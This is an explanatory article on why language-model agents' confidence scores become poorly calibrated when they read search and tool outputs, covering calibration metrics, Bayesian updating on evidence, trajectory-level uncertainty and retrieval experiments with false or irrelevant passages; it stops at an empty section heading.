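# Why language models' confidence becomes unreliable when agents read tool outputs

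## Confidence, calibration and the agent loop

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, a browser, a database or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the tool's reply goes into the text, and the model continues from there.

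People who use agents, and software that acts on agents' answers, need some idea of how far to trust each answer. They usually get this from a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability that the answer is right. Often it doesn't, even when a model answers from memory. Tool outputs add to the problem because they can change both the model's answer and the probabilities behind it, and accuracy and confidence may not change by the same amount.

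### The agent loop

The usual form of the loop goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. At step t the model works from a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each a is an action by the model and each o is something that came back to it: the question to begin with, and after that tool outputs, meaning the text that a tool returns. The model may also write a "thought", a piece of reasoning that changes nothing outside and only lengthens the context. Its next-token probabilities depend on everything in the context, so a sentence from a stranger's web page can shift the eventual answer just as a sentence of the model's own can.

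*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of one such search. The agent had to identify someone who was headmaster of a school in the 1940s to 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The question comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The agent could use "Search" to query Google and get the title, snippet and address of each of the top ten results, or "Visit" to fetch a page and get a summary of the parts relevant to its goal. The model also had to state its confidence at every step.

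| Step | What the model does | What the tool adds to the context | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for a headmaster turned ambassador in the 1970s | Ten search results | 70% |
| 2 | Rewords the same query | Ten search results | 65% |
| 3 | Searches for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | Ten search results | 60% |
| 4 | Searches for the laureate, the headmaster and the ambassador together | Ten search results | 55% |
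| 5 | Opens the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | A summary of the page | 85% |
| 6 | Searches for Nobel laureates among the alumni of Mfantsipim School | Ten search results | 90% |
| 7 | Opens a page to confirm the answer | A summary of the page | 95% |

Bartels is the right answer. By step 7 the context still held the question, up to fifty search results, a page summary and everything the model had written, because Li and colleagues did not compress the agent's memory. This run was short compared with their agents' average of about 32 steps on BrowseComp questions, where the limit was 80 tool calls. The whole sequence of actions and tool outputs is called the trajectory. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves with a two-step counterexample that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the trajectory.

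### Three ways to get a confidence score

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model states a probability, called its verbal confidence, in words or numbers, either with its answer or in a follow-up exchange. This takes almost no extra computation and works on commercial models whose makers withhold the underlying probabilities. However, models use very little of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten answers per question from three small reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

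Token-level confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

where q_t is the probability that the model gave to token number t, given the question and the tokens already written. Longer answers multiply more numbers below 1 and so score lower. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.36 and a length-corrected score of 0.71. In an agent there is a further choice to make, since one can read the tokens of the last step alone or average over every step; Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use both as baselines.

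Token scores are also very sensitive to the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets, kept each answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the preceding text. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because a model tends to give high probability to words it has just chosen in the same setting. But the ranking of the answers by score also changed, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change in text reversed whether verbal or token-level confidence had the smaller calibration error. Kim and Kang varied instructions and involved no tools, but a tool output also adds preceding text, usually a lot of it, so there is little reason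 to expect an agent's token scores to stay stable.

The remaining method is to put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, the score is 0.6, as defined in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). Free-form answers need an extra step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second model to reduce each reply to a short answer before counting. This method takes a lot of compute for an agent, because every sample is a complete search.

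Sampling shows the spread of answers as well as the winner. Entropy puts a number on that spread:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where p_k is the probability of option k. Six answers of Paris, three of Rome and one of Berlin give about 1.30 bits; ten of Paris give zero. The options can be next tokens instead of whole answers, and then H measures how open the model's choice of the next word is. Entropy takes no account of the truth. Ten answers of Rome also give zero.

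A model can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users and downstream programs normally see only the generated text, so in practice they rely on verbal confidence, while token probabilities matter to researchers and to systems with direct access to them.

### Measuring calibration

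A confidence score c is calibrated if, among all answers with confidence p, a fraction p are right. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct.

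Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say the value depends partly on where the bin boundaries are set, which authors rarely justify.

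The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a plainer meaning than its name. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one had the higher confidence, with ties counting one half:

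$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 0.2 from every score leaves it unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, and 36 of those are right. It gives the other 40 at 70%, and 8 of those are right. Accuracy is 60% in the high group and 20% in the low one, so

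$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.60 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.20 - 0.70| = 0.21 + 0.20 = 0.41$$

which is dreadful. On average the model states 85% and gets 44%.

AUROC compares each of the 44 right answers with each of the 56 wrong ones, which makes 2,464 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 36 × 32 = 1,152 pairs, and the two tie in 36 × 24 + 8 × 32 = 1,120. Counting ties as halves gives 1,712 out of 2,464, or about 0.69. The confidence is badly calibrated but still informative, because an answer at 95% is three times as likely to be right as one at 70%. Someone with time to check only some of the answers should start with the 70% group.

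A model can also be well calibrated when its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave all 100 answers at 44%, ECE would be zero, but AUROC would be 0.5 because every answer would have the same score. If someone instead relabelled "95%" as 60% and "70%" as 20%, ECE would fall to zero while AUROC stayed at 0.69. Recalibration does roughly the same thing. A large ECE is often easier to repair than a low AUROC because relabelling can correct the scores but can't add a ranking they didn't already contain.

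The Brier score combines both properties. Here it is 0.38, which a standard decomposition splits into three terms: 0.17 added for the calibration gaps, 0.04 subtracted for separating easy questions from hard ones, and 0.25 added that depends only on the overall accuracy of 44%. The relabelling removes the calibration term, lowering the score to 0.21.

Real models can be overconfident overall and still give higher probabilities where they are more likely to succeed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and stated a probability for each before trying. Of the 87 that remained after an audit, it solved 9, against a mean forecast of 0.617. ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than forecasting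 0.5 every time would have given, yet AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are few for estimating an AUROC, and a forecast before an attempt differs from confidence in a finished answer. But *BrowseConf* (2025) found the same pattern in the confidence web-search agents stated after answering. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, even though no model got more than about 53% right at a stated 90–94%.

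### Calibration of models without tools

Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters were well calibrated when the models saw the lettered options first, and calibration improved with model size. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, appeared to make calibration worse, but a single adjustment to how sharply the probabilities peak corrected much of the error. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested the next year's assistants and found that asking them to state their confidence as a number often gave better calibration than sampling several answers and measuring their agreement. On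 trivia questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.140 using the agreement of ten samples and 0.068 using its stated confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues have since offered an explanation of why raw models are calibrated. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would reduce its training loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can in effect predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. In tests on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, raw models that replied with a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated when their confidence was measured by sampling answers. Models with assistant training were not, and neither were raw models that reasoned step by step first. An agent's answer depends on reasoning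 it has yet to write and pages it has yet to open, so the theory gives no reason to expect the agent to be calibrated.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that long reasoning improved calibration. Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings. On trivia, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version, at almost equal accuracy. These results seem to conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, but both can be true because Yoon and colleagues measured verbal confidence, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among samples. The gain from reasoning is also not uniform. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also reports better verbal calibration on reasoning tasks, but models replied "I don't know"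 to factual questions much less often.

The broadest baseline for 2026 is *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 commercial models without tools on 200 unpublished four-option questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four question categories, so overconfidence was not universal. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the ranking does not reflect calibration alone. The leading models now have successors, and their makers publish little that would update these results. Sanz-Guerrero and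 von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

### What it means for confidence to degrade

When researchers write that tools "degrade" a model's confidence, they may mean that calibration error has grown, that the model is more confident in its wrong answers, or that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. These need not happen together. Suppose the model in the worked example is given a search engine and now gets 80 of the 100 questions right, but gives every answer at 95% confidence. ECE falls from 0.41 to 0.15, and the Brier score from 0.38 to 0.18. However, average confidence in the wrong answers rises from 0.81 to 0.95, and AUROC drops from 0.69 to 0.5 because right and wrong answers now have the same confidence. Whether search seems to have improved or damaged the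 model's confidence therefore depends on whether one measures ECE or AUROC.

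## What probability theory says about updating on tool outputs

It takes many answers to check whether a model is calibrated, but probability theory also sets a standard for a single update: how far the probability of an answer should move, given what a tool returned. The rule is Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

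$$\frac{P(A \mid o)}{P(\neg A \mid o)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid \neg A)}$$

Here A means that a candidate answer is right, and o is the tool output. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the output is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. If the ratio is 1, the probability of A should not change, however long and relevant the output looks.

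Suppose an agent gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, which is odds of 3 to 7. It then opens a page that is twice as likely to turn up if the answer is right than if it is wrong. The odds become 6 to 7, or about 46%. Two more pages of the same strength, written independently, would raise the odds to 24 to 7, or about 77%. But if those two pages are copies of the first, the agent should stay at 46%, because once the first page exists, its copies are equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong.

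Some tools return an answer of their own, as a calculator does. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out the likelihood ratio for this case. Suppose the tool is right with probability r, and that when the truth is y, a fraction ν of its wrong outputs are the particular answer v. When the tool returns v, the ratio in favour of v over y is

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)\,\nu}$$

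If a tool is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 40. If nine in ten of its errors are v, the ratio is only about 4.4. A single "trust level" for a tool therefore isn't enough, because the weight its output deserves also depends on how common that particular error is. How plausible the model already found v belongs in the prior odds, and including it in the likelihood ratio as well would count it twice.

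### Copies and shared sources

Most pages on a topic are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Two newspapers may rely on the same interview and each add errors of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, start from a standard result for reports with normally distributed errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

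$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 1.9. For yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time, Shao and colleagues calculate the exact value. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at a correlation of 1. The common advice to count each source once is therefore correct only for perfect copies. Anywhere else it throws evidence away.

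Shao and colleagues then gave four commercial models 2,976 problems of this kind and stated the reliability and dependence of the reports in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave agreeing sources almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them too much weight at every level, including 2.9 for perfect copies, where the correct weight was 1. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Telling the two accurate models to count each source once made them less accurate when the reports were independent.

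So some models can handle dependent evidence when they know how dependent it is. Search engines don't normally supply that information, and it can't always be inferred from the text. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the content of reports can be right both when one report is a copy and when the two are independent. In the earlier illustration, two identical pages justify 46% if one copies the other and 63% if they were written independently. Unless an agent knows where the pages came from, it must give the same number in both cases, and it will be at least 8 points off in one of them.

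### Searching for a favoured answer

The likelihood ratio also depends on how the agent found the page. An agent looking for the headmaster who became an ambassador can search for that description or, once it has a candidate, for the candidate's name. A supportive page is weaker evidence after a search by name, because the query made such a page likely.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search by description turns up a page supporting a given candidate 40% of the time if he is the right man and 10% of the time if he isn't. The ratio is 4, so a 30% belief that he is the right man rises to 63%. A search for his name finds a supporting page 95% of the time if he is the right man, but also 70% of the time if he isn't, because many people with long careers fit part of a description. That ratio is about 1.4, so a 30% belief rises only to 37%. An agent that gives the page from the name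 search as much weight as the page from the description search ends up 26 points too confident.

Looking up a candidate by name is still sensible. If the search finds nothing supportive, the belief should fall from 30% to about 7%, a much larger drop than after a failed search by description. Some details are also strong evidence whichever query produced them. For example, a page that confirms an unusual career step in the right decade would be hard to find for the wrong man.

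The average of 37% and 7%, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 30%. Before any search, an agent that updates correctly cannot expect to become more confident in one particular answer. Its confidence in whichever answer is leading can still rise on average, because the leading answer can change. Rising confidence during a search is therefore not necessarily an error, but it is one if confidence in the same answer tends to rise whether that answer is right or wrong.

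Researchers have begun to look for confirmation bias in agents. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) classes a run as showing it if about half or more of the run's tool calls pursue the same wrong answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), nearly all the tested models were more likely to adopt a wrong candidate when the document supporting it came first. Under Bayes' theorem, the order of a fixed set of evidence doesn't affect the final probability. But the agents chose which results to open, so part of the effect may come from what they read rather than how they weighed it.

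### From single steps to a whole trajectory

People usually want to know whether an agent's whole trajectory will succeed, not just its next step. Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for the two. They compare a step score with whether the step achieved its local goal, and a trajectory score with whether the whole task succeeded. The trajectory score must be calibrated at each checkpoint separately, because otherwise underconfidence early in the runs could cancel overconfidence late in them.

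It is tempting to get the trajectory score by multiplying the step scores. Lin and colleagues show with a coin that this can fail. Two steps must both succeed, and each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated at each step. The product is 1/4. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the trajectory succeeds 1/2 of the time. If the first needs heads and the second needs tails, it never succeeds. In general,

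$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, and σ_1 and σ_2 are their standard deviations. An outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). With both probabilities at 1/2, this is 1/4 + ρ/4. Step scores contain no information about ρ, so improving their calibration can't solve the problem.

For longer trajectories, let p_k be the overall chance that step k succeeds and q_k the chance that it succeeds given that every earlier step did. Multiplying the q's gives the trajectory's true success rate R exactly. Multiplying the p's gives an approximation, and Lin and colleagues bound its error:

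$$\left|R - \prod_{k=1}^{T} p_k\right| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|, \qquad q_k - p_k = \rho_k\,\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}$$

R_{k−1} is the chance that no step before k has failed, ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and a clean record up to then, and σ_k is the standard deviation of the outcome of step k, as before. For a step with p_k = 0.9 and a correlation of 0.1, the gap between q_k and p_k is 0.03 if half of all runs are still clean at that point, and 0.09 if only a tenth are. Weak correlations therefore matter more as runs get longer. The bound also becomes useless. With 20 steps, a 90% success rate at each and a correlation of about 0.13, it exceeds 1, and the error of a probability can never be larger than 1 anyway.

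Early mistakes tend to cause later ones, which makes errors positively correlated. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being correct then underestimates the probability that all of them are correct. Positive correlation therefore can't explain an overconfident product, which has to come from the scores the agent reports for each step. In the one set of chained questions where Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation, the reported scores raised the product by about 0.47, and the correlation offset only about 0.05 of that. The correlation was barely distinguishable from zero.

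Both results assume that a failed step ruins the trajectory. But many agents often recover from failed steps by rewording a query that found nothing, calling a tool again after an error or abandoning a bad plan. If an agent makes two independent searches with a 50% chance each and needs only one to work, it succeeds 75% of the time, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%. Multiplying works if a step counts as successful whenever the task can still be completed after it. However, nobody can observe that during the run, and estimating it amounts to the original problem of estimating the agent's chance of success.

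### Where an agent's uncertainty comes from

Lin and colleagues sort the uncertainty in agents into five sources.

| Source | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity or chance in the task (aleatoric uncertainty) | An instruction with several valid readings | Ask for clarification |
| Missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) | An outdated fact in the model | Look it up, or pass the question on |
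| Tools and environment | An unreliable service, or search results that contradict each other | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated error | An early misreading that later steps build on | Replan or go back |
| Other agents | Several agents agree because they share a mistake | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

Reducible and irreducible uncertainty overlap. A faulty search result looks like random error when it arrives, but the agent can often reduce the uncertainty by searching again. Tool noise also comes from outside the model, so examining the model more closely won't measure it. If an agent copies a date from a page, high token probabilities may show only that the page stated the date clearly.

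Accumulated error has attracted most of the theory. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty U_i of each of N steps into one score:

$$U_{\text{agent}}^2 = \frac{(W_1 U_1)^2 + \dots + (W_N U_N)^2}{N}$$

The weight W_i is larger when the agent seems to have strayed. A small statistical model estimates whether it has from how well the thoughts, actions and tool outputs fit the question and each other. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the method reached an AUROC of 0.78 for Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.61 for the best single-step method. For GPT-4o on multiple-choice exam questions, the gain was only from 0.61 to 0.63. Neither result shows that the scores are calibrated. The method also assumes that the uncertainty at each step is measured accurately, but a tool output can make that measurement inaccurate.

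Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, instead split the entropy of a decision y_t on a question x into two parts:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + I(y_t; y_{<t} \mid x)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions y_{<t} are fixed. The second is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones, which is the uncertainty inherited from them. Suppose an agent picks one of two pages at random and faithfully copies its answer, and the two pages give different answers. The agent looks certain at the last step, where the entropy is zero, because the one bit of uncertainty was all in the choice of page. This is a good reason not to rely on last-step confidence, and Zhang and colleagues add that information from the full trajectory can lower but never raise the best achievable error under a proper scoring rule. However, Duan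 and colleagues assume that the earlier decisions completely determine what the tools return, so their model doesn't cover a search engine that gives different results on different days. It also doesn't capture the harm done by a page that is wrong every time, since such a page adds no variation.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, put tool outputs back in. Their total for a trajectory is the uncertainty of the initial task plus, for each turn, one term for the agent's action and one for what comes back:

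$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(\text{task}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[U(a_i \mid \text{history}) + U(o_i \mid a_i, \text{state})\bigr]$$

With entropy as the measure U, this is the chain rule of probability. The last term is hard to estimate. One could use the probability that the agent's own model assigns to the text it receives, but when Oh and colleagues tried this on messages from a simulated customer, the agent's values differed markedly from those of the model that had written the messages. Their formula also leaves out how much to trust a tool's reply, a limitation they acknowledge.

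Even a perfect total would not be a probability of failure, because an agent can have high entropy simply when several next steps are equally good. Information-seeking steps, such as database queries, can also resolve earlier doubts as well as pass on earlier mistakes. Oh and colleagues found that averaging uncertainty over turns did little to separate failed runs from successful ones on a customer-service benchmark. On the benchmark's telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than successful ones.

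### How real models update

In classical decision theory, an agent that can't see the true state of the world keeps a probability for every possible state and revises it by Bayes' theorem after each observation. This gives the right update only when the agent has the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of each observation in each possible state. As Lin and colleagues note, language-model agents generally have no explicit model of how observations arise. Their probabilities come out of a trained network, and nothing in the theory guarantees that the network approximates Bayes' theorem, so how it updates has to be measured.

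Kawada and Kellis used arithmetic problems to measure how language models update on reported answers. They recorded a model's probabilities for various answers, told it that a tool or a user had produced one of them, and recorded the probabilities again. Under Bayes' rule, a one-unit difference in log-odds before the report should remain a one-unit difference afterwards. In nine open models, only 0.20 to 0.65 of a unit remained. If 0.4 of a unit remains, odds of 10 to 1 against the tool's answer shrink to about 2.5 to 1 even before the model counts that answer as evidence.

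Shrinking the initial log-odds doesn't necessarily make calibration worse. The benchmark of 1 assumes that the model's initial probabilities are well calibrated, and if they were overconfident, shrinking them could help. But all nine models kept less of their initial belief when the same number came from a tool than when it came from a user. Gemma 4 E4B kept 0.60 of its initial log-odds after a user's message and none after a tool's. This difference is harder to justify, because under Bayes' theorem a more reliable source should have a higher likelihood ratio, but the prior should count in full whatever the source.

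## Experiments that vary the retrieved passages

Kawada and Kellis gave their models one reported answer at a time, but a search tool usually returns several paragraphs, some of them wrong or irrelevant. To test how this mixture affects confidence, researchers keep the questions fixed and change the passages. Most use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents for a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This amounts to one turn of the agent loop, except that the model doesn't choose the query.

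### Confidence with ordinary search results

*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, HotpotQA and Bamboogle have questions that need facts from more than one place, and Natural Questions consists of real Google queries. For each question, the model received three Wikipedia passages from either BM25, which matches keywords, or Contriever, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. The model reasoned step by step, then stated an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

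Expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the four datasets, ranged from 0.409 for Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 to 0.583 for a small Qwen-based reasoning model with Contriever. It was 0.57 to 0.76 on Bamboogle but only 0.17 to 0.27 on StrategyQA, where guessing gets about half the answers right, which limits how far confidence can exceed accuracy.

These scores are poor, but they were worse without retrieval. When the models answered from memory, using a simpler prompt, their average ECE ranged from 0.538 to 0.682. With the same prompt and retrieved passages, it ranged from 0.418 to 0.548. ECE fell in all eight combinations of model and retriever, and AUROC rose in seven. Liu, Wang and colleagues' conclusion that noisy retrieval damages calibration is therefore relative to a model that receives only a correct passage, not one that receives no passages.

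### Adding false or useless passages

In the controlled test, the model received a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the extra passages at about the same length as the correct one. They came in three types:

- False passages support a wrong answer. One question asked which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. The correct passage named Rigel VII, and the false ones named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8.
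- Related passages share a person, a relation or a topic with the question but don't contain enough to answer it.
- Irrelevant passages are about something else, such as sourdough bread for a question about the Paris climate agreement.

Liu, Wang and colleagues report full results for two of the models. The figures below are averages over the four question sets and three positions of the correct passage (first, second and last).

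| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Correct and two false | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Correct and two related | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Correct and two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

False passages harmed calibration by far the most. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that ECE on Natural Questions and Bamboogle rose by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model. These must be percentage points, because Llama's ECE on those two sets rose from about 0.11 to 0.45, a relative increase of more than 300%.

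Mean confidence for the same two sets stayed at about the level it had with the correct passage alone, even though the models got far more answers wrong. AUROC was about 0.5, so confidence no longer helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones either.

Mean confidence rose with related or irrelevant passages. ECE changed by only 1 to 7 points, so if the models were already overconfident, their confidence can have risen only modestly. The ranking worsened more, with AUROC falling by 5 to 13 points.

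The order of the passages also mattered, although it wouldn't if the model updated its confidence by Bayes' theorem. With two false passages in the prompt, moving the correct one from first place to last lowered Llama's average ECE from 0.525 to 0.445 and raised its AUROC from 0.431 to 0.599.

### Conflicting passages and missing doubt

Confidence stays flat after the models read false passages, which suggests that they don't account for disagreement between sources. How much that disagreement should lower their confidence depends on the question. If three passages that look equally trustworthy each name a different planet, and the model has no other information about the subject, its confidence in each planet should be about 33%.

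On a yes-or-no question, however, both false passages must support the same wrong answer. If each passage is independently right 90% of the time, one passage justifies 90% confidence. Two passages against one also justify 90% confidence in the majority answer, because one passage on each side cancels out. A model could therefore weigh the evidence sensibly on StrategyQA, keep the same confidence, and be wrong nearly every time because the experimenters had made most of the passages false. Llama's results there look a bit like this, with an ECE of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.33. But the flat confidence that Liu, Wang and colleagues plotted comes from Natural Questions and Bamboogle, where it is hard to justify because false passages can name different answers.

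In the *Simpsons* example, Llama did detect the disagreement, but it didn't lower its confidence nearly enough. It chose Omicron Persei 8 as "the most direct statement" and gave 80%, which it described as moderate confidence because of the conflict.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points to one possible reason. It examined the internals of small models as they answered from memory, and found that the components producing the stated confidence depended on which answer the model had chosen but were largely insensitive to whether it was right. If the same holds when there are passages, a model first chooses an answer from the conflicting passages and then rates it, and the passages that disagree have little effect on the rating. Small models may also just state high numbers whatever they read. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion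 parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage. This can't be the whole explanation, because confidence in the NOVA experiments did change when the extra passages were useless.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) reports similar tests on larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tests used science questions (SciQ), trivia questions and school maths problems (GSM8K). For the maths problems, the "evidence" was a worked solution. The table gives GPT-4o's mean stated confidence and accuracy on 200 questions from each of two sets.

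| Evidence in the prompt | SciQ: confidence | SciQ: accuracy | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 92.4% | 24.0% |
| Full correct evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| Full evidence plus contradicting sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| False version of the evidence | 87.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
| About half of the correct evidence | 94.8% | 82.0% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
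| Evidence for another question | 86.1% | 70.0% | 89.0% | 19.5% |

Contradicting sentences barely lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, so it was reasonable that they barely lowered its confidence. The contradictions were also milder than those in NOVA. Kim and colleagues kept all the correct evidence and added half as many sentences that contradicted parts of it, whereas in NOVA, Liu, Wang and colleagues set two fluent passages against one. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell further when contradicting sentences were added to the maths problems, from 95% to 78%, but its confidence fell only from 99.8% to 94.9%.

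When all the evidence was false, GPT-4o was rightly less confident than it had been with no evidence, but its confidence fell far too little on the maths problems. GPT-3.5's confidence on those problems rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

When a model is given a single false document, any doubt has to come from what the model already knows. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, asked small open models trivia questions with a correct document, a version with the answer replaced by a wrong one, or an irrelevant document. Llama 3 8B got 71% right with no document, 89% with the correct one and 36% with the false one, so the false document led it to give up many answers it had known. Across the four models compared, stated confidence was higher with the correct document than with the false one in only about 20% of cases. The other 80% includes ties, which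 must be frequent for models that use few distinct numbers. A score based on the models' internal activations told the two documents apart in 79% of cases, so the activations contained information about the difference that stated confidence didn't reflect. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports a similar pattern without relying on stated confidence, since misleading text often made models of 7 to 12 billion parameters consistently wrong with low measured uncertainty.

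### Does more text raise confidence?

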